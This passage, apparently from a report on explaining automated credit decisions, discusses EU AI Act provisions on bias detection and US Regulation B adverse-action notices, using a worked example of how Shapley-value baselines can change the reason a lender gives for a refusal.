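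An individual explanation cannot reveal a gap between groups, because that requires other people's results. Measuring the gap also requires data on group membership, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the article does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can go through the market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems in each country, to obtain the documentation that the Act requires. These bodies are better placed than an applicant to find out that a model like F or H produces unequal outcomes.

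### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since long before machine learning was common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

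Attributions fit this duty better than the European one, because a ranked list of features is close to what the notice requires. The commentary accepts two baselines for scoring systems: the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the average of all applicants. The lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either baseline. For a scorecard that adds up points, comparison with the second baseline gives the marginal Shapley values.

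The two baselines can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history:

| Baseline | Average points: income, history | Applicant's shortfall: income, history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 30, 50 | 10, 20 | Credit history |
| All applicants | 50, 45 | 30, 15 | Income |

The lender could defend either notice. A notice based on conditional Shapley values would be harder to defend, because these values can give weight to a factor the model does not use, as they do to group membership under F. Even an accurate notice does little to help an applicant with a discrimination claim. A refused member of group B would read "income" under F and "branch" under H, and would need other applicants' results to learn that only H refuses high-income members of her group.
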